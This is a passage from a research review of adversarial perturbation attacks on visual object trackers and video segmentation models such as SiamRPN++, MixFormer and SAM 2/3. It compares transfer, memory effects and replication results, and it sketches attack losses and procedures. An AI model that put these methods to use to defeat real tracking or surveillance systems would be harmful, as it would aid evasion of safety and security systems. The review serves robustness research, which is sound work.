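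Perturbations made to steer the box on one tracker did not steer it convincingly on another. Targeted success was 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for all six pairs, compared with 23.8 to 74.6 per cent for direct attacks. The transferred perturbations did worse even than FGSM, which barely worked and scored 7.7 to 7.9 per cent.

Guo and colleagues suggest that SPARK runs too few iterations per frame for its perturbations to transfer. They did not test this, and more iterations could also fit the perturbation more closely to the source tracker.

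### The Cooling-Shrinking Attack outside SiamRPN++

Yan and colleagues applied the search-region generator they had trained on SiamRPN++ to other trackers without changing it. On LaSOT, DaSiamRPN's success fell 13 per cent, from 0.458 to 0.400, and DiMP's fell 12 per cent, from 0.559 to 0.492. The success of DaSiamRPN with UpdateNet, a module that updates the template, fell by a similar percentage. SiamRPN++'s own success had fallen 64 per cent, from 0.496 to 0.180.

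The paper says the attack "effectively" deceives these trackers and calls its transferability "good", then "impressive" in the conclusion. The results don't support the stronger wording, since DiMP under attack still scored almost as well as SiamRPN++ did on clean video. The transfer ratio is unknown because Yan and colleagues did not train a generator on DaSiamRPN or DiMP. If a generator trained on either tracker did as much damage to it as theirs did to SiamRPN++, the ratio would be about 0.2.

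The attack works much better against a closely related tracker. Nakka and Salzmann tested the Cooling-Shrinking search-region attack, trained on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, against the MobileNet version. That tracker's precision on OTB100 was 44.1 per cent under attack, while other papers report about 86 per cent on clean video. This drop of about 42 points is as large as the one Yan and colleagues measured on the tracker they had trained the attack against.

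Nakka and Salzmann's own generator also worked well on the MobileNet version and on SiamMask, but neither attack generalised well to SiamFC. They conjecture that this is because SiamFC has a different backbone and no region proposal network, the component that scores and adjusts anchor boxes in SiamRPN++. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### AMGA replaces the source tracker with image classifiers

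Tian and colleagues designed the adaptive meta-gradient attack (AMGA) for transfer. It uses a pool of eight convolutional image classifiers, including AlexNet, MobileNetV2, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Trackers often start from backbones trained to classify images, so a perturbation that disrupts many classifiers may also disrupt the features a tracker uses.

In each round, the attack draws n + 1 classifiers at random. During "meta-training", it combines the class probabilities pᵢ(x) of the first n:

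p(x) = Σ βᵢ·pᵢ(x), with Σ βᵢ = 1.

The attack learns the weights βᵢ as it runs. It then changes the perturbation δ to increase the cross-entropy loss L between the combined prediction and the correct class. Tracking benchmarks don't supply the class labels these classifiers use, so the attack presumably uses the classifiers' own predictions as the correct classes.

Because every round uses a different group of classifiers, the gradient can change direction sharply. AMGA smooths these changes with momentum:

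mₖ₊₁ = 0.9·mₖ + ∇L/‖∇L‖,
δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + α·sign(mₖ₊₁).

In a refinement called "meta-testing", the attack takes one more gradient step on the remaining classifier, which discourages changes that work only on the first n models. The attack also randomly rescales and pads the image during optimisation, before the final blurring.

Tian and colleagues tested seven trackers. The last four in the table are transformers, including SeqTrack, which outputs its box coordinates as a sequence of tokens. The scores are for success.

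| Tracker | OTB100, clean | OTB100, noise | OTB100, AMGA | LaSOT, clean | LaSOT, noise | LaSOT, AMGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 0.673 | 0.645 | 0.533 | 0.457 | 0.428 | 0.224 |
| SiamRPN++ | 0.639 | 0.626 | 0.420 | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.283 |
| DiMP | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.363 | 0.569 | 0.513 | 0.371 |
| MixFormer | 0.690 | 0.639 | 0.388 | 0.702 | 0.682 | 0.443 |
| TransT | 0.678 | 0.648 | 0.464 | 0.642 | 0.641 | 0.458 |
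| OSTrack | 0.676 | 0.592 | 0.374 | 0.691 | 0.678 | 0.492 |
| SeqTrack | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.386 | 0.698 | 0.658 | 0.430 |

Perturbations computed on convolutional networks can damage transformer trackers. MixFormer, OSTrack and SeqTrack, which use transformers even for feature extraction, each lost about 44 per cent of their success on OTB100. The results do not show that one family is more vulnerable than another, since SiamCAR lost the smallest share of any tracker on OTB100 (21 per cent) and the largest on LaSOT (51 per cent).

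Noise accounts for little of the damage on these two benchmarks but almost three quarters of it for TransT on GOT-10k, where the tracker's average overlap fell from 0.723 to 0.623 with noise and to 0.586 under attack.

Tian and colleagues report no direct attacks on the seven trackers for comparison. RTAA, which uses the attacked tracker's gradients, had lowered average overlap on OTB100 by 0.657 for SiamRPN++ and 0.622 for DiMP. AMGA lowered it by 0.219 and 0.301, which would give transfer ratios of about a third and a half, though the two studies used different perturbation sizes.

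It is also unclear whether AMGA changes only the initial frame. The paper reports a speed of 1.1 frames per second and discusses how perturbations differ between consecutive frames. Both would make more sense if the attack changed every frame.

### Which parts of AMGA matter

The paper's ablation uses SiamRPN++ on OTB100.

| Version of the attack | Drop in success |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.013 |
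| Random rescaling and padding only | 0.094 |
| Meta-gradient learning only | 0.132 |
| Full attack without momentum | 0.144 |
| Full attack without blurring | 0.154 |
| Full attack | 0.219 |

Each component seems to help, and momentum and blurring each account for about a third of the total benefit. The ablation does not vary the number of classifiers or compare the meta-testing step with adding the last classifier to the group, so it cannot separate the benefit of meta-learning from that of using several models.

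The results of the blurring test are hard to interpret. The attack reduced success by 0.259 with a blur of standard deviation 0.5, but by only 0.154 with no blur, although such a light blur should make little difference. The attack at 0.5 may have been stronger because its perturbation was larger. The paper's image-quality scores (peak signal-to-noise ratios) imply that colour values changed by a root mean square of about 12 units at 0.5, compared with 7 units at the chosen value of 1.0. Heavy blurring did seem to weaken the attack, since at 2.0 the change was about 10 units but the drop in success was only 0.166.

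Tian and colleagues also report that AMGA lowered SiamRPN++'s success more than the IoU attack (a drop of 0.196) or SPARK used as a black-box attack (a drop of 0.066). They probably took the figures for those two attacks from other papers. *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* lists scores that imply almost exactly the same drops, but from a clean score of 0.696, whereas SiamRPN++ started at 0.639 in AMGA's tests. Relative to these clean scores, AMGA lowered success by 34% and the IoU attack by 28%. SPARK's 2.7-point loss of precision in this comparison equals its transfer result from MobileNetV2 to ResNet-50, and does not measure how SPARK performs with access to the tracker.

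### Blur, similar regions and human shapes

An attacker may not need to tune a perturbation to any particular network if the change would disrupt trackers in general. *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (2021) blurs frames as though the camera or target had moved. Using SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 as the source, the study compared two versions of this attack with SPARK and Cooling-Shrinking on OTB100. Both versions lowered precision more than SPARK or Cooling-Shrinking did on two versions of DiMP and on KYS, a related discriminative tracker. The paper does not claim the same advantage on SiamRPN++ with MobileNetV2, the only attacked tracker that closely resembled the source. Cooling-Shrinking had transferred well to that tracker in Nakka and Salzmann's experiments.

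*Saliency-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Visual Trackers* exploits similar-looking regions, which distract most trackers, so its attack might transfer well. The attack weights the features of the search region according to the target's detailed appearance and a text description. The paper reports that it works on several types of tracker, but that alone isn't evidence of transfer, since an attacker could recompute the perturbation with each tracker's gradients.

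Xie and colleagues found a more visible pattern that transferred to some extent. They optimised each of their umbrella patterns against a single tracker and tested it on others using recorded video. The pattern made for MixFormer transferred best, with an average success rate of 18.2 per cent, and looked roughly like a standing person. Trackers of any architecture might mistake such a shape for the pedestrian they are following.

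That pattern came from a simple version of the attack. Another version, which shrinks the box progressively to draw the drone in more smoothly, had a transfer success rate of 4.0 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent for the simple version. Finer control over the box made the attack less transferable, which is consistent with SPARK's failure to steer unfamiliar trackers.

Perturbations that steer one tracker can also steer closely related trackers. Nakka and Salzmann's universal patterns transferred this way, as did the fake target of Li and colleagues, though less well. Both attacks train on many videos, whereas SPARK fits its perturbation to the video it attacks.

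### What makes two trackers fail together

Perturbations hardly transferred between SPARK's three trackers, even though the trackers resize their crops in the same way and the algorithm cuts the source tracker's search region around the attacked tracker's last box. A shared crop is therefore not enough for transfer, though it seems necessary, because a perturbation has to reach the second tracker at the right place and scale.

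A poorly aligned crop weakens an attack, as Guo and colleagues found when they withheld the attacked tracker's box. They didn't vary the crop's resolution, which also differs between tracker families. If two search regions cover the same area, a spot in a perturbation designed for a 255-pixel crop becomes about 25 per cent wider, in pixels, in MixFormer's 320-pixel crop. AMGA's random rescaling should make a perturbation less sensitive to this change in size, but its ablation doesn't include the full attack without rescaling.

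The evidence on shared backbones is mixed. Liang and colleagues trained FAN on SiamFC, which uses AlexNet, and tested it on three other trackers. By every measure except precision, it did more damage to SiamRPN with an AlexNet backbone than to SiamRPN with a different one. They suggest the shared backbone explains this. SiamRPN++ had the smallest loss, up to 32 per cent, and they attribute its resistance to its ability to correct small position errors.

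The Cooling-Shrinking results show that an attack can transfer between trackers with different backbones. When perturbations made for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 were applied to the MobileNet version, Cooling-Shrinking lowered precision by about 42 points and SPARK by 16.1. Cooling-Shrinking trains a generator to find changes that work across thousands of frames, and these may be less specific to one network than the perturbation SPARK builds up over a few steps on each frame. This explanation is a guess, because the two attacks also use different losses and possibly different perturbation sizes.

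A shared backbone does not guarantee transfer either. The version of DiMP that Yan and colleagues attacked uses ResNet-50, like their source tracker, SiamRPN++, but its success score fell by only 12 per cent. DaSiamRPN, which has the same type of output head as SiamRPN++ but a simpler backbone, lost 13 per cent. Li and colleagues' universal attack did the most damage to Ocean, which is anchor-free like the attack's source tracker, and less to SiamRPN and SiamRPN++, which use anchors. These trackers differ in too many other ways for the results to isolate the effect of the output head.

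Transfer is strongest when trackers share most of their network. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* tested perturbations across SAM 2 and four trackers built on it, all using the same large model. SAM 2's quality score fell from 0.836 on clean video to 0.076 under a direct attack on the first frame. Transferred first-frame perturbations lowered the trackers' scores to between 0.076 and 0.192. Perturbations applied throughout the video transferred less evenly, with scores of 0.447 to 0.642, compared with 0.420 for the direct attack on SAM 2. The trackers' different ways of managing stored memories gave them little protection against an attack on the network they share.

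Multi-object trackers show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tested five and found that perturbations transferred best between trackers with a common architectural lineage. Perturbations from Samba lowered MeMOTR's combined detection and identity score by 11 to 12 points, while those from the other three trackers lowered it by about 7.

A loss that attacks features might also transfer better than one that attacks scores or boxes, because trackers with different output heads may still extract similar features. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* includes a loss that makes the target's features resemble those of distracting objects. Removing it weakened the first-frame attack, raising SAM 2's quality score from 0.076 to 0.202. But this ablation measured the direct attack, so it doesn't establish that the feature loss helps transfer. The AMGA paper attributes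 its attack's success to disrupted features, but the attack's loss acts on the classifiers' output probabilities, so it doesn't settle the question either.

There is better evidence for optimising against several trackers at once. Wu and colleagues found that a car texture made for one Siamese tracker had no noticeable effect on two others, while a texture optimised against all three affected each of them. An attacker can therefore target several known trackers with one perturbation. However, the combined texture was tested only on the trackers it was optimised against, so its effect on an unfamiliar tracker remains unknown.

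## What template updating does to an attack

Many trackers replace or supplement the first template while they run, which could either weaken an attack or prolong it. If an attacker alters only the first template, an updating tracker might soon store clean crops of the target and recover, while SiamRPN++ would compare every later frame with the altered template. If the attacker instead perturbs later frames until the box sits on a patch of road, an updating tracker might store the road as its new target and keep following it after the perturbations end.

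A tracker can also stay lost with an uncorrupted template if its search region no longer contains the target. A corrupted template can mislead the tracker even while the target is in view.

### Updating and fixed trackers under continuous attack

Guo and colleagues built updating versions of their three SiamRPN++ trackers with DSiam, a method that adapts a Siamese tracker using the tracker's own results. They computed SPARK perturbations on the fixed versions and applied them to the updating ones. The table gives the percentage-point drop in precision on OTB100.

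| Backbone | Fixed template | Updating with DSiam |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 54.1 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.8 | 37.1 |

The paper concludes that updating made the trackers easier to attack, because they learned from results that the attack had already corrupted. That holds for two of the three trackers, but only the ResNet-50 result suggests that updating did much harm. The difference for the MobileNetV2 tracker is small. Under attack, its precision was 32.3 per cent without updating and 31.0 per cent with it. Updating had also raised its clean precision from 86.4 to 87.8 per cent, which accounts for about half of the extra drop.

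Updating made the box harder to steer. Targeted success fell from 74.6 to 65.9 per cent with AlexNet and from 51.4 to 44.4 per cent with MobileNetV2. This may be because the attacker computed the perturbations using the fixed trackers. As an updating tracker adapts, its gradients differ more from those the attacker used, and steering requires more precision than making the tracker lose its target. An attacker who used the updating tracker's gradients might do better at both kinds of attack.

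In transfer tests on LaSOT, Yan and colleagues' Cooling-Shrinking generator lowered DaSiamRPN's success by 0.058, to 0.400, with a fixed template and by 0.066, to 0.399, with UpdateNet. The attack therefore erased the small benefit of updating and left the two versions about equal. It did little damage to either version, so UpdateNet may have had few badly wrong boxes to update the template from.

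Both studies perturbed every frame, so a tracker may have failed because it stored a bad template or only because each new frame was perturbed.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To measure what persists after an attack, a researcher could attack a tracker for a fixed number of frames, then count how many clean frames the tracker needs to find the target again. When the attack stops, the researcher would copy the tracker's state and continue the same video from that state in four ways.

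| Box when the clean frames begin | Stored templates | Likely cause if the tracker stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| As the attack left it | As the attack left them | Either or both |
| Moved back to the target | As the attack left them | Corrupted templates |
| As the attack left it | Restored from before the attack | Misplaced search region |
| Moved back to the target | Restored from before the attack | Neither; the video is hard to track |

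The baseline would be the same tracker with updating switched off. The length of the attack matters too. If a tracker updates every 50 frames, a 20-frame attack may end before the tracker updates its template.

One-shot attacks on the template are a limited version of this experiment because they stop after one frame. But a tracker with a fixed template keeps using the altered one throughout, so in that case lasting damage is not evidence of how updating affects an attack.

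### One-shot attacks after a restart

VOT's restarts are a better test of whether a new template helps, although they give the tracker a template from a correct box, which helps more than one from its own predictions would. On VOT2018, Liu and colleagues compared their universal shuffle attack with the one-shot template attack of Chen, Yan and colleagues, and concluded that the one-shot attack fails on later frames once the tracker has restarted.

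Their results are less clear-cut. VOT2018's failure score is approximately the number of failures per 100 frames, so it can be used to estimate each tracker's total failures over the benchmark's roughly 21,000 frames.

| Tracker | Failures, clean | Failures, one-shot | Failures, universal | Expected average overlap, clean | One-shot | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN | 65 | 360 | 470 | 0.338 | 0.082 | 0.055 |
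| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 50 | 240 | 430 | 0.413 | 0.115 | 0.072 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 50 | 280 | 550 | 0.411 | 0.101 | 0.056 |
| SiamMask | 50 | 140 | 550 | 0.406 | 0.165 | 0.043 |

The one-shot attack added about 190 failures for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 and almost 300 for SiamRPN. If it had stopped working at the first restart, it could have added only about one failure per video, or 60 in total. The most likely explanation is that the test also perturbed each new template, perhaps with the pattern computed from the first one. Yan and colleagues' template attack also raised SiamRPN++'s failures, to about 240, which suggests that their generator ran again after every restart.

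The one-shot attack seems to have weakened. On OTB100, which has no restarts, it reduced the success of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 to 26.2 per cent, close to the universal attack's 23.6. On VOT2018, which restarts the tracker after a failure, it caused little more than half as many failures as the universal attack. Liu and colleagues infer the effect of restarting from these totals. Separate failure rates before and after the first restart would be more direct evidence.

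### What MixFormer and ROMTrack could store

A tracker normally updates its template without a correct box, so the rule for choosing which crops to keep matters a lot. MixFormer stores only the crop with the highest confidence score from each interval, and only if that crop scores at least 0.5 when compared with the first template.

This should block many wrong boxes. Suppose clean crops of the target score 0.9 and a crop of the attacker's false target scores 0.6. The false crop passes the threshold, but MixFormer won't store it if the same interval contains even one clean crop. If the attack lasts for the whole interval, the false crop may have the highest score and become the online template. A perturbation that also raises the false crop's score could get it stored after a much shorter attack.

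A false template could keep drawing the tracker to the wrong region after it is stored. If the online template shows road and the search region contains the same road, MixFormer's attention will match the two well even on clean frames. The first template still shows the real target, so the result depends on which match is stronger. MixFormer could also store a correctly placed crop that contains the attacker's noise.

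If the attacker altered the first template, MixFormer's check on new templates might hinder recovery, because it would compare clean crops of the target with the altered template and might reject them. Even if MixFormer accepted a clean crop, it would keep the altered template alongside it, so updating could weaken the attack but not remove it.

Contamination can pass more directly from one frame to the next through ROMTrack's variation tokens. The equations that Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues give for these tokens contain no confidence check. Both the hybrid template and the search region attend to the tokens, and the resulting hybrid template features become the next set of tokens. One perturbed frame could therefore affect several clean ones.

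How long an attack's effect lasts depends on how much of it carries over from each frame to the next. After ten clean frames, about 0.1 per cent remains if half carries over each time, compared with about 35 per cent if 90 per cent does. These carry-over rates are assumed, and a real network would not shrink an error by the same fraction in every frame. ROMTrack's inherent template attends only to itself, so the search region cannot contaminate it, which should help the tracker recover.

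### Attacks on trackers with a memory

SAM 2 and its successor SAM 3 permanently store features from the first frame. They also store features from recent frames, replacing the oldest of these when the memory is full. Unlike Siamese trackers, they encode the whole frame, so the target cannot fall outside a search region. If the model still cannot find a visible target after an attack ends, the stored memory is the likely cause.

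Some evidence suggests the memory resists brief attacks. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) reports that perturbing only the first frame did not significantly reduce SAM 2's accuracy, while perturbing several past frames did. The paper calls this growing damage an "avalanche effect" and proposes UAP-SAM2, a universal perturbation that attacks consecutive frames.

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* found that the effect of perturbing only the first frame depends on the attack used. Two attacks designed for still images lowered SAM 2's quality score only slightly, from 0.836 to 0.816 and 0.803. UAP-SAM2, restricted to the first frame, lowered it to 0.245, and the paper's own attack, DistractAttack, lowered it to 0.076.

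DistractAttack optimises the first frame for its effect on later ones. At each step, it runs SAM 2 for up to 20 frames on a clean and an attacked copy of the video to find distractors that SAM 2 might confuse with the target. Looking 20 frames ahead helped, but an attack that used only the first frame already lowered the score to 0.131.

The first-frame attack usually made SAM 2 report that the target was absent. On average, SAM 2 reported a visible target as absent in 65.7 per cent of frames and drifted to another place in 9.3 per cent. Without the attack, both rates were below 1 per cent. A box tracker such as SiamRPN++ cannot report that its target is absent, so a version that updates its template would have to store some other part of the scene. SAM 2's results show that damage can persist in memory, but they don't show how often a box tracker would store a false target.

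*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) explains why a target can survive in memory when the model's output is blank. The model converts soft values into a yes-or-no mask for its output but builds the memory from the soft values themselves. An attack can push every value just below the threshold and still leave a visible trace of the target for later frames.

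Their universal perturbation, AUV, therefore attacks the memory directly. Let E be the clean memory of the first frame, E′ the attacked one, and E₀ the memory the model would build if nothing were marked as the target. With n values in each memory, the loss for the first frame is

L_init = ‖E′ − E₀‖²/n + exp(−10·‖E′ − E‖²/n).

The first term makes the attacked memory more like one with no target. The second is 1 when the attacked memory equals the clean one and approaches 0 as they become less similar. For later frames, a separate loss reduces the differences between positions in the features the model obtains using its memory, so that no position stands out as the target.

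AUV uses the same pattern on every video, with changes of up to 10 units. Shen and colleagues tested it on SAM 3, marking the target with a correct mask in the first frame. The scores range from 0 to 100 and combine mask overlap with outline accuracy.

| Frames attacked | DAVIS17 | YouTube-VOS 2019 | MOSEv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 89.7 | 78.4 |
| First frame only | 23.3 | 24.1 | 29.5 |
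| All except the first | 9.6 | 15.3 | 20.3 |
| All | 8.4 | 14.0 | 21.1 |

When AUV perturbed only the first frame, SAM 3 usually failed to recover on the clean frames that followed, partly because it never discards its first memory and partly because it builds later memories from its own failed predictions. A clean first memory did not protect it while the attack continued on later frames.

An attack can also start after the model has stored many clean frames. When AUV started at frame 20 on DAVIS17, SAM 3's score fell by at least half in 88.1 per cent of the remaining frames that it had tracked successfully without an attack. UAP-SAM2 caused the same loss in 43.6 per cent. Because the attack ran to the end of the video, these figures measure how quickly it overcomes the clean memories, not how long corrupted memories last.

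If such an attack stopped after 20 frames, SAM 3 would still have a clean memory of the first frame and would gradually replace its corrupted memories of recent frames. *See No Evil* (2025), which covers attacks on multi-object trackers, describes a similar limit. In a history of T frames, one corrupted entry affects the next T − 1 decisions before it drops out. The indirect effect could last longer, because the tracker may use the corrupted entry to produce new ones.

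More careful memory management has helped only slightly. AUV reduced the score of a mid-sized SAM 2 model on DAVIS17 from 89.0 to 12.1. When Shen and colleagues randomly dropped 75 per cent of the model's temporary memories at each frame, the score under attack rose to 18.2. SAMURAI, a version of SAM 2 that uses the target's motion to choose memories, reached 20.7. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, giving less weight to low-confidence memories raised the quality score from 0.420 to 0.476 when the attack perturbed the whole video. In all these tests, the perturbation remained on every frame, so most replacement memories were corrupted too.

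## Siamese and transformer trackers under the same attacks

Most attack papers test a few trackers under settings that differ from paper to paper, so their results are weak evidence of whether transformer trackers resist attacks better than Siamese ones. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues compared the two types directly in a replication study that tested four published attacks on seven trackers, using the official code and the networks released by the trackers' developers.

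The seven trackers tested are three transformers (TransT, MixFormer and ROMTrack), two Siamese trackers (SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN) and two discriminative trackers (DiMP and PrDiMP). The attacks are SPARK, RTAA, the IoU attack and the Cooling-Shrinking Attack. All seven trackers ran on GOT-10k, but the tests on UAV123 and the short-term videos of VOT2022 covered only transformer trackers.

### Ten pairings without a result

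Four attacks and seven trackers make 28 pairings, and the study marks ten of them as not applicable.

| Attack | What the study's version needs | Trackers tested | Trackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | Scored candidates with boxes | TransT, SiamRPN, DaSiamRPN | MixFormer, ROMTrack, DiMP, PrDiMP |
| RTAA | Scored candidates with boxes | TransT, SiamRPN, DaSiamRPN | MixFormer, ROMTrack, DiMP, PrDiMP |
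| Cooling-Shrinking | A template and a search region | All except DiMP and PrDiMP | DiMP, PrDiMP |
| IoU attack | One predicted box | All seven | None |

TransT outputs the scored candidates that SPARK and RTAA need, but MixFormer and ROMTrack output only one box. The researchers chose not to transfer perturbations computed on another tracker because they wanted SPARK and RTAA to use each tracker's own gradients. They ran the Cooling-Shrinking Attack only as a transfer attack from SiamRPN++.

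The paper's introduction claims that transformer backbones "made these models robust to many existing attack approaches", but the study provides no evidence of this for SPARK and RTAA. If an attack's loss function does not fit a tracker's output, researchers have to rewrite the loss before they can test how the tracker responds to the perturbed pixels.

Other researchers have attacked DiMP with the Cooling-Shrinking generator and an adapted RTAA. The replication team later found a way to attack MixFormer and ROMTrack too. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) builds a loss from the single predicted box. Under this attack, average overlap on GOT-10k fell from 0.729 to 0.006 for ROMTrack and from 0.696 to 0.002 for MixFormer.

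### Average overlap on GOT-10k

The table gives each tracker's average overlap on GOT-10k, with the percentage lost in brackets.

| Tracker | Clean | Cooling-Shrinking | IoU attack | SPARK | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | 0.729 | 0.716 (1.8%) | 0.597 (18.1%) | – | – |
| TransT | 0.723 | 0.679 (6.1%) | 0.532 (26.4%) | 0.137 (81.1%) | 0.048 (93.4%) |
| MixFormer | 0.696 | 0.638 (8.3%) | 0.625 (10.2%) | – | – |
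| PrDiMP | 0.645 | – | 0.585 (9.3%) | – | – |
| DiMP | 0.602 | – | 0.549 (8.8%) | – | – |
| SiamRPN | 0.406 | 0.382 (5.9%) | 0.364 (10.3%) | 0.279 (31.3%) | 0.032 (92.1%) |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.389 | 0.314 (19.3%) | 0.320 (17.7%) | 0.255 (34.4%) | 0.037 (90.5%) |

RTAA made all three trackers it ran on fail almost completely, and TransT's attention layers gave it no useful protection. SPARK did far more damage to TransT than to the two Siamese trackers. TransT's average overlap was almost twice theirs before the attack and about half theirs afterward.

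Only the IoU attack covers all seven trackers. MixFormer and ROMTrack kept the highest average overlaps under it, so they are the best choices from this list if only that attack matters. However, they already had much of their lead before the attack. TransT lost the largest share of its score, and ROMTrack lost the second largest. TransT fell from second place to fifth, behind both discriminative trackers.

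The paper ranks the discriminative trackers "immediately after the transformer trackers", which overlooks TransT's fall. The ranking also depends on the measure. Under attack, PrDiMP had an IoU above 0.5 in 69.6 per cent of frames and ROMTrack in 67.8 per cent. At a threshold of 0.75, ROMTrack led with 53.6 per cent, against 42.1 per cent for PrDiMP.

The four smallest losses under the IoU attack, from 8.8 to 10.3 per cent, are too close to rank, because the attack starts from random noise and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. SiamRPN's share of frames above the 0.75 threshold rose slightly under attack, from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent.

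The Siamese trackers in this comparison are also weak. SiamRPN's average overlap without an attack was 40.6 per cent, while Chen, Yan and colleagues reported 60.8 per cent for SiamRPN on GOT-10k in their one-shot attack paper, perhaps with a different implementation or set of videos. SiamRPN++, the stronger Siamese tracker that most attack papers use, was used only to generate the Cooling-Shrinking perturbations. The large gap in scores under attack is therefore partly due to comparing newer trackers with older ones.

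A stronger query attack removes most of the apparent difference between Siamese and transformer trackers. On OTB100, Hou and colleagues' low-frequency noise harmed the transformer tracker GRM about as much as it harmed the Siamese tracker SiamRPN++.

### A larger limit did not always mean a stronger attack

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues also varied the perturbation limit ε for SPARK and RTAA when attacking TransT on UAV123. They tested limits of 2.55, 5.1, 10.2, 20.4 and 40.8 units, or 1 to 16 per cent of the range of a colour value. Each attack ran ten iterations per frame, with steps of 1 unit for RTAA and 0.3 for SPARK.

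SPARK's precision and success curves for the five limits overlapped. RTAA became stronger as the limit rose to 10.2, then stayed the same. It did more damage than SPARK at every limit except the smallest. The authors conclude that changing the perturbation level may have little effect on tracking results, and suggest that noise carried over from earlier frames makes the attacks less sensitive to ε.

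A simpler reason to be cautious is that, in their pseudocode, ε does not limit the total noise in either attack. In SPARK, it limits only one frame's contribution, so even at the smallest limit, 30 stored contributions in the same direction would add up to more than 75 units. The larger limits may have little effect, because ten steps of 0.3 can change a contribution by at most 3 units from one frame to the next. In RTAA, ε limits each of the ten additions within a frame, so the total could reach ten times ε.

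If the code matches the pseudocode, the experiment varied a setting without controlling the strength of the noise. It does not show that TransT responds the same way to faint and strong perturbations.

The perturbed frames support this interpretation. In the VOT2022 video "bubble", the researchers counted the search regions whose structural similarity to the clean version fell below 50 per cent under the SPARK attack.

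| Limit ε | Search regions below 50% similarity | Their average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 7 | 36.9% |
| 5.1 | 7 | 41.0% |
| 10.2 | 13 | 41.1% |
| 20.4 | 13 | 42.0% |
| 40.8 | 14 | 42.5% |

Even when limited to 1 per cent of the colour range, SPARK's noise visibly distorted seven search regions. In many other frames of the same video, it was almost invisible at every limit.

This version of SPARK also ran ten iterations on every frame, whereas the original averaged about 2.3. The extra iterations could explain some of the distortion. If the GOT-10k test used the same schedule, they could also explain some of the damage to TransT.

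RTAA's noise became more visible as ε rose. In follow-up tests on TransT-M, the version of TransT with several templates, Nokabadi and colleagues measured an average similarity of 60.1 per cent for search regions perturbed by RTAA, compared with 94.4 per cent for those perturbed by SPARK. RTAA's near-total success on GOT-10k may therefore have required noise that a viewer would notice.

### The IoU attack stalls on ROMTrack

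For the IoU attack, the researchers varied ζ, a limit on the size of the whole perturbation. They tested ROMTrack on UAV123 with limits of 8,000, 10,000 (the original value) and 12,000. If ζ limits the L2 norm, as in Jia and colleagues' paper, these values correspond to about 5 to 7 units per colour value when the noise is spread evenly over a 1,280 by 720 pixel frame.

| Limit ζ | Success | Precision | Normalised precision |
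|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.7% | 90.8% | 85.3% |
| 8,000 | 66.9% | 89.3% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 | 65.5% | 87.8% | 81.7% |
| 12,000 | 63.6% | 86.3% | 79.7% |

On UAV123, the IoU attack did more damage with more noise, but even the largest noise limit lowered ROMTrack's success score by only 8.8 per cent. The authors consider this good robustness.

However, the researchers weakened the attack to save time by stopping its noise-adding loop after ten steps. The original algorithm has no such cap. ROMTrack lost 18.1 per cent of its average overlap on GOT-10k, about three times its loss of success on UAV123 with the original limit. The videos also differ, so the cap on steps may explain only part of the gap.

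When the attack had not finished a video after 48 hours, the researchers stopped it, discarded the unfinished results and restarted it from different random noise. It then moved on to the next video in less than two hours. The published scores therefore exclude the unfinished runs. If the attack stalled because it could not find effective noise, the scores overstate how reliably it works. An attacker could restart it in the same way on a stored video, but not on live video.

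### Masks lost more than boxes on VOT2022

The VOT2022 experiment compared two kinds of output. TransT-SEG uses one network to predict both a box and a mask of the target's shape. MixFormerM pairs MixFormer with AlphaRefine, a separate network that predicts the mask. The table gives the percentage by which each score fell under attack, and a negative number means the score improved.

| Tracker and attack | Expected average overlap, boxes | Expected average overlap, masks | Accuracy, boxes | Accuracy, masks | Robustness, boxes | Robustness, masks |
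|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT-SEG, Cooling-Shrinking | 4.7 | 8.4 | −1.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| TransT-SEG, IoU attack | 22.7 | 33.2 | −4.9 | 5.2 | 26.3 | 27.9 |
| TransT-SEG, RTAA | 83.3 | 86.6 | 8.7 | 28.8 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| TransT-SEG, SPARK | 96.0 | 97.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| MixFormerM, Cooling-Shrinking | −1.7 | 4.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 2.6 |
| MixFormerM, IoU attack | 18.8 | 39.0 | 4.4 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 23.1 |

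Masks lost a larger share of their score than boxes in almost every comparison, though they usually still scored higher after the attack. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues stress the difference in accuracy and call the other differences for TransT-SEG negligible. That fits its robustness scores, but under the IoU attack its expected average overlap fell by 33.2 per cent to 0.334 with masks and by only 22.7 per cent to 0.231 with boxes.

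For MixFormerM, a second network, AlphaRefine, outlines the target on the perturbed frame. The mask results therefore measure both networks, while the box results measure only the tracker. The larger loss for masks doesn't mean that MixFormer itself tracks worse in the mask evaluation.

The box scores are strangely low even without an attack. Clean box accuracy was 0.472 for TransT-SEG and 0.479 for MixFormerM, although the box versions of these trackers average about 0.7 on GOT-10k, even counting frames in which they have lost the target. The evaluation may have compared boxes with mask annotations, which would lower the scores. If an object fills half of a perfectly fitted box, the box and the mask have an IoU of only 0.5. This is a guess, since the paper describes the annotations as boxes, but if it is correct, the comparison between box and mask outputs is much less informative.

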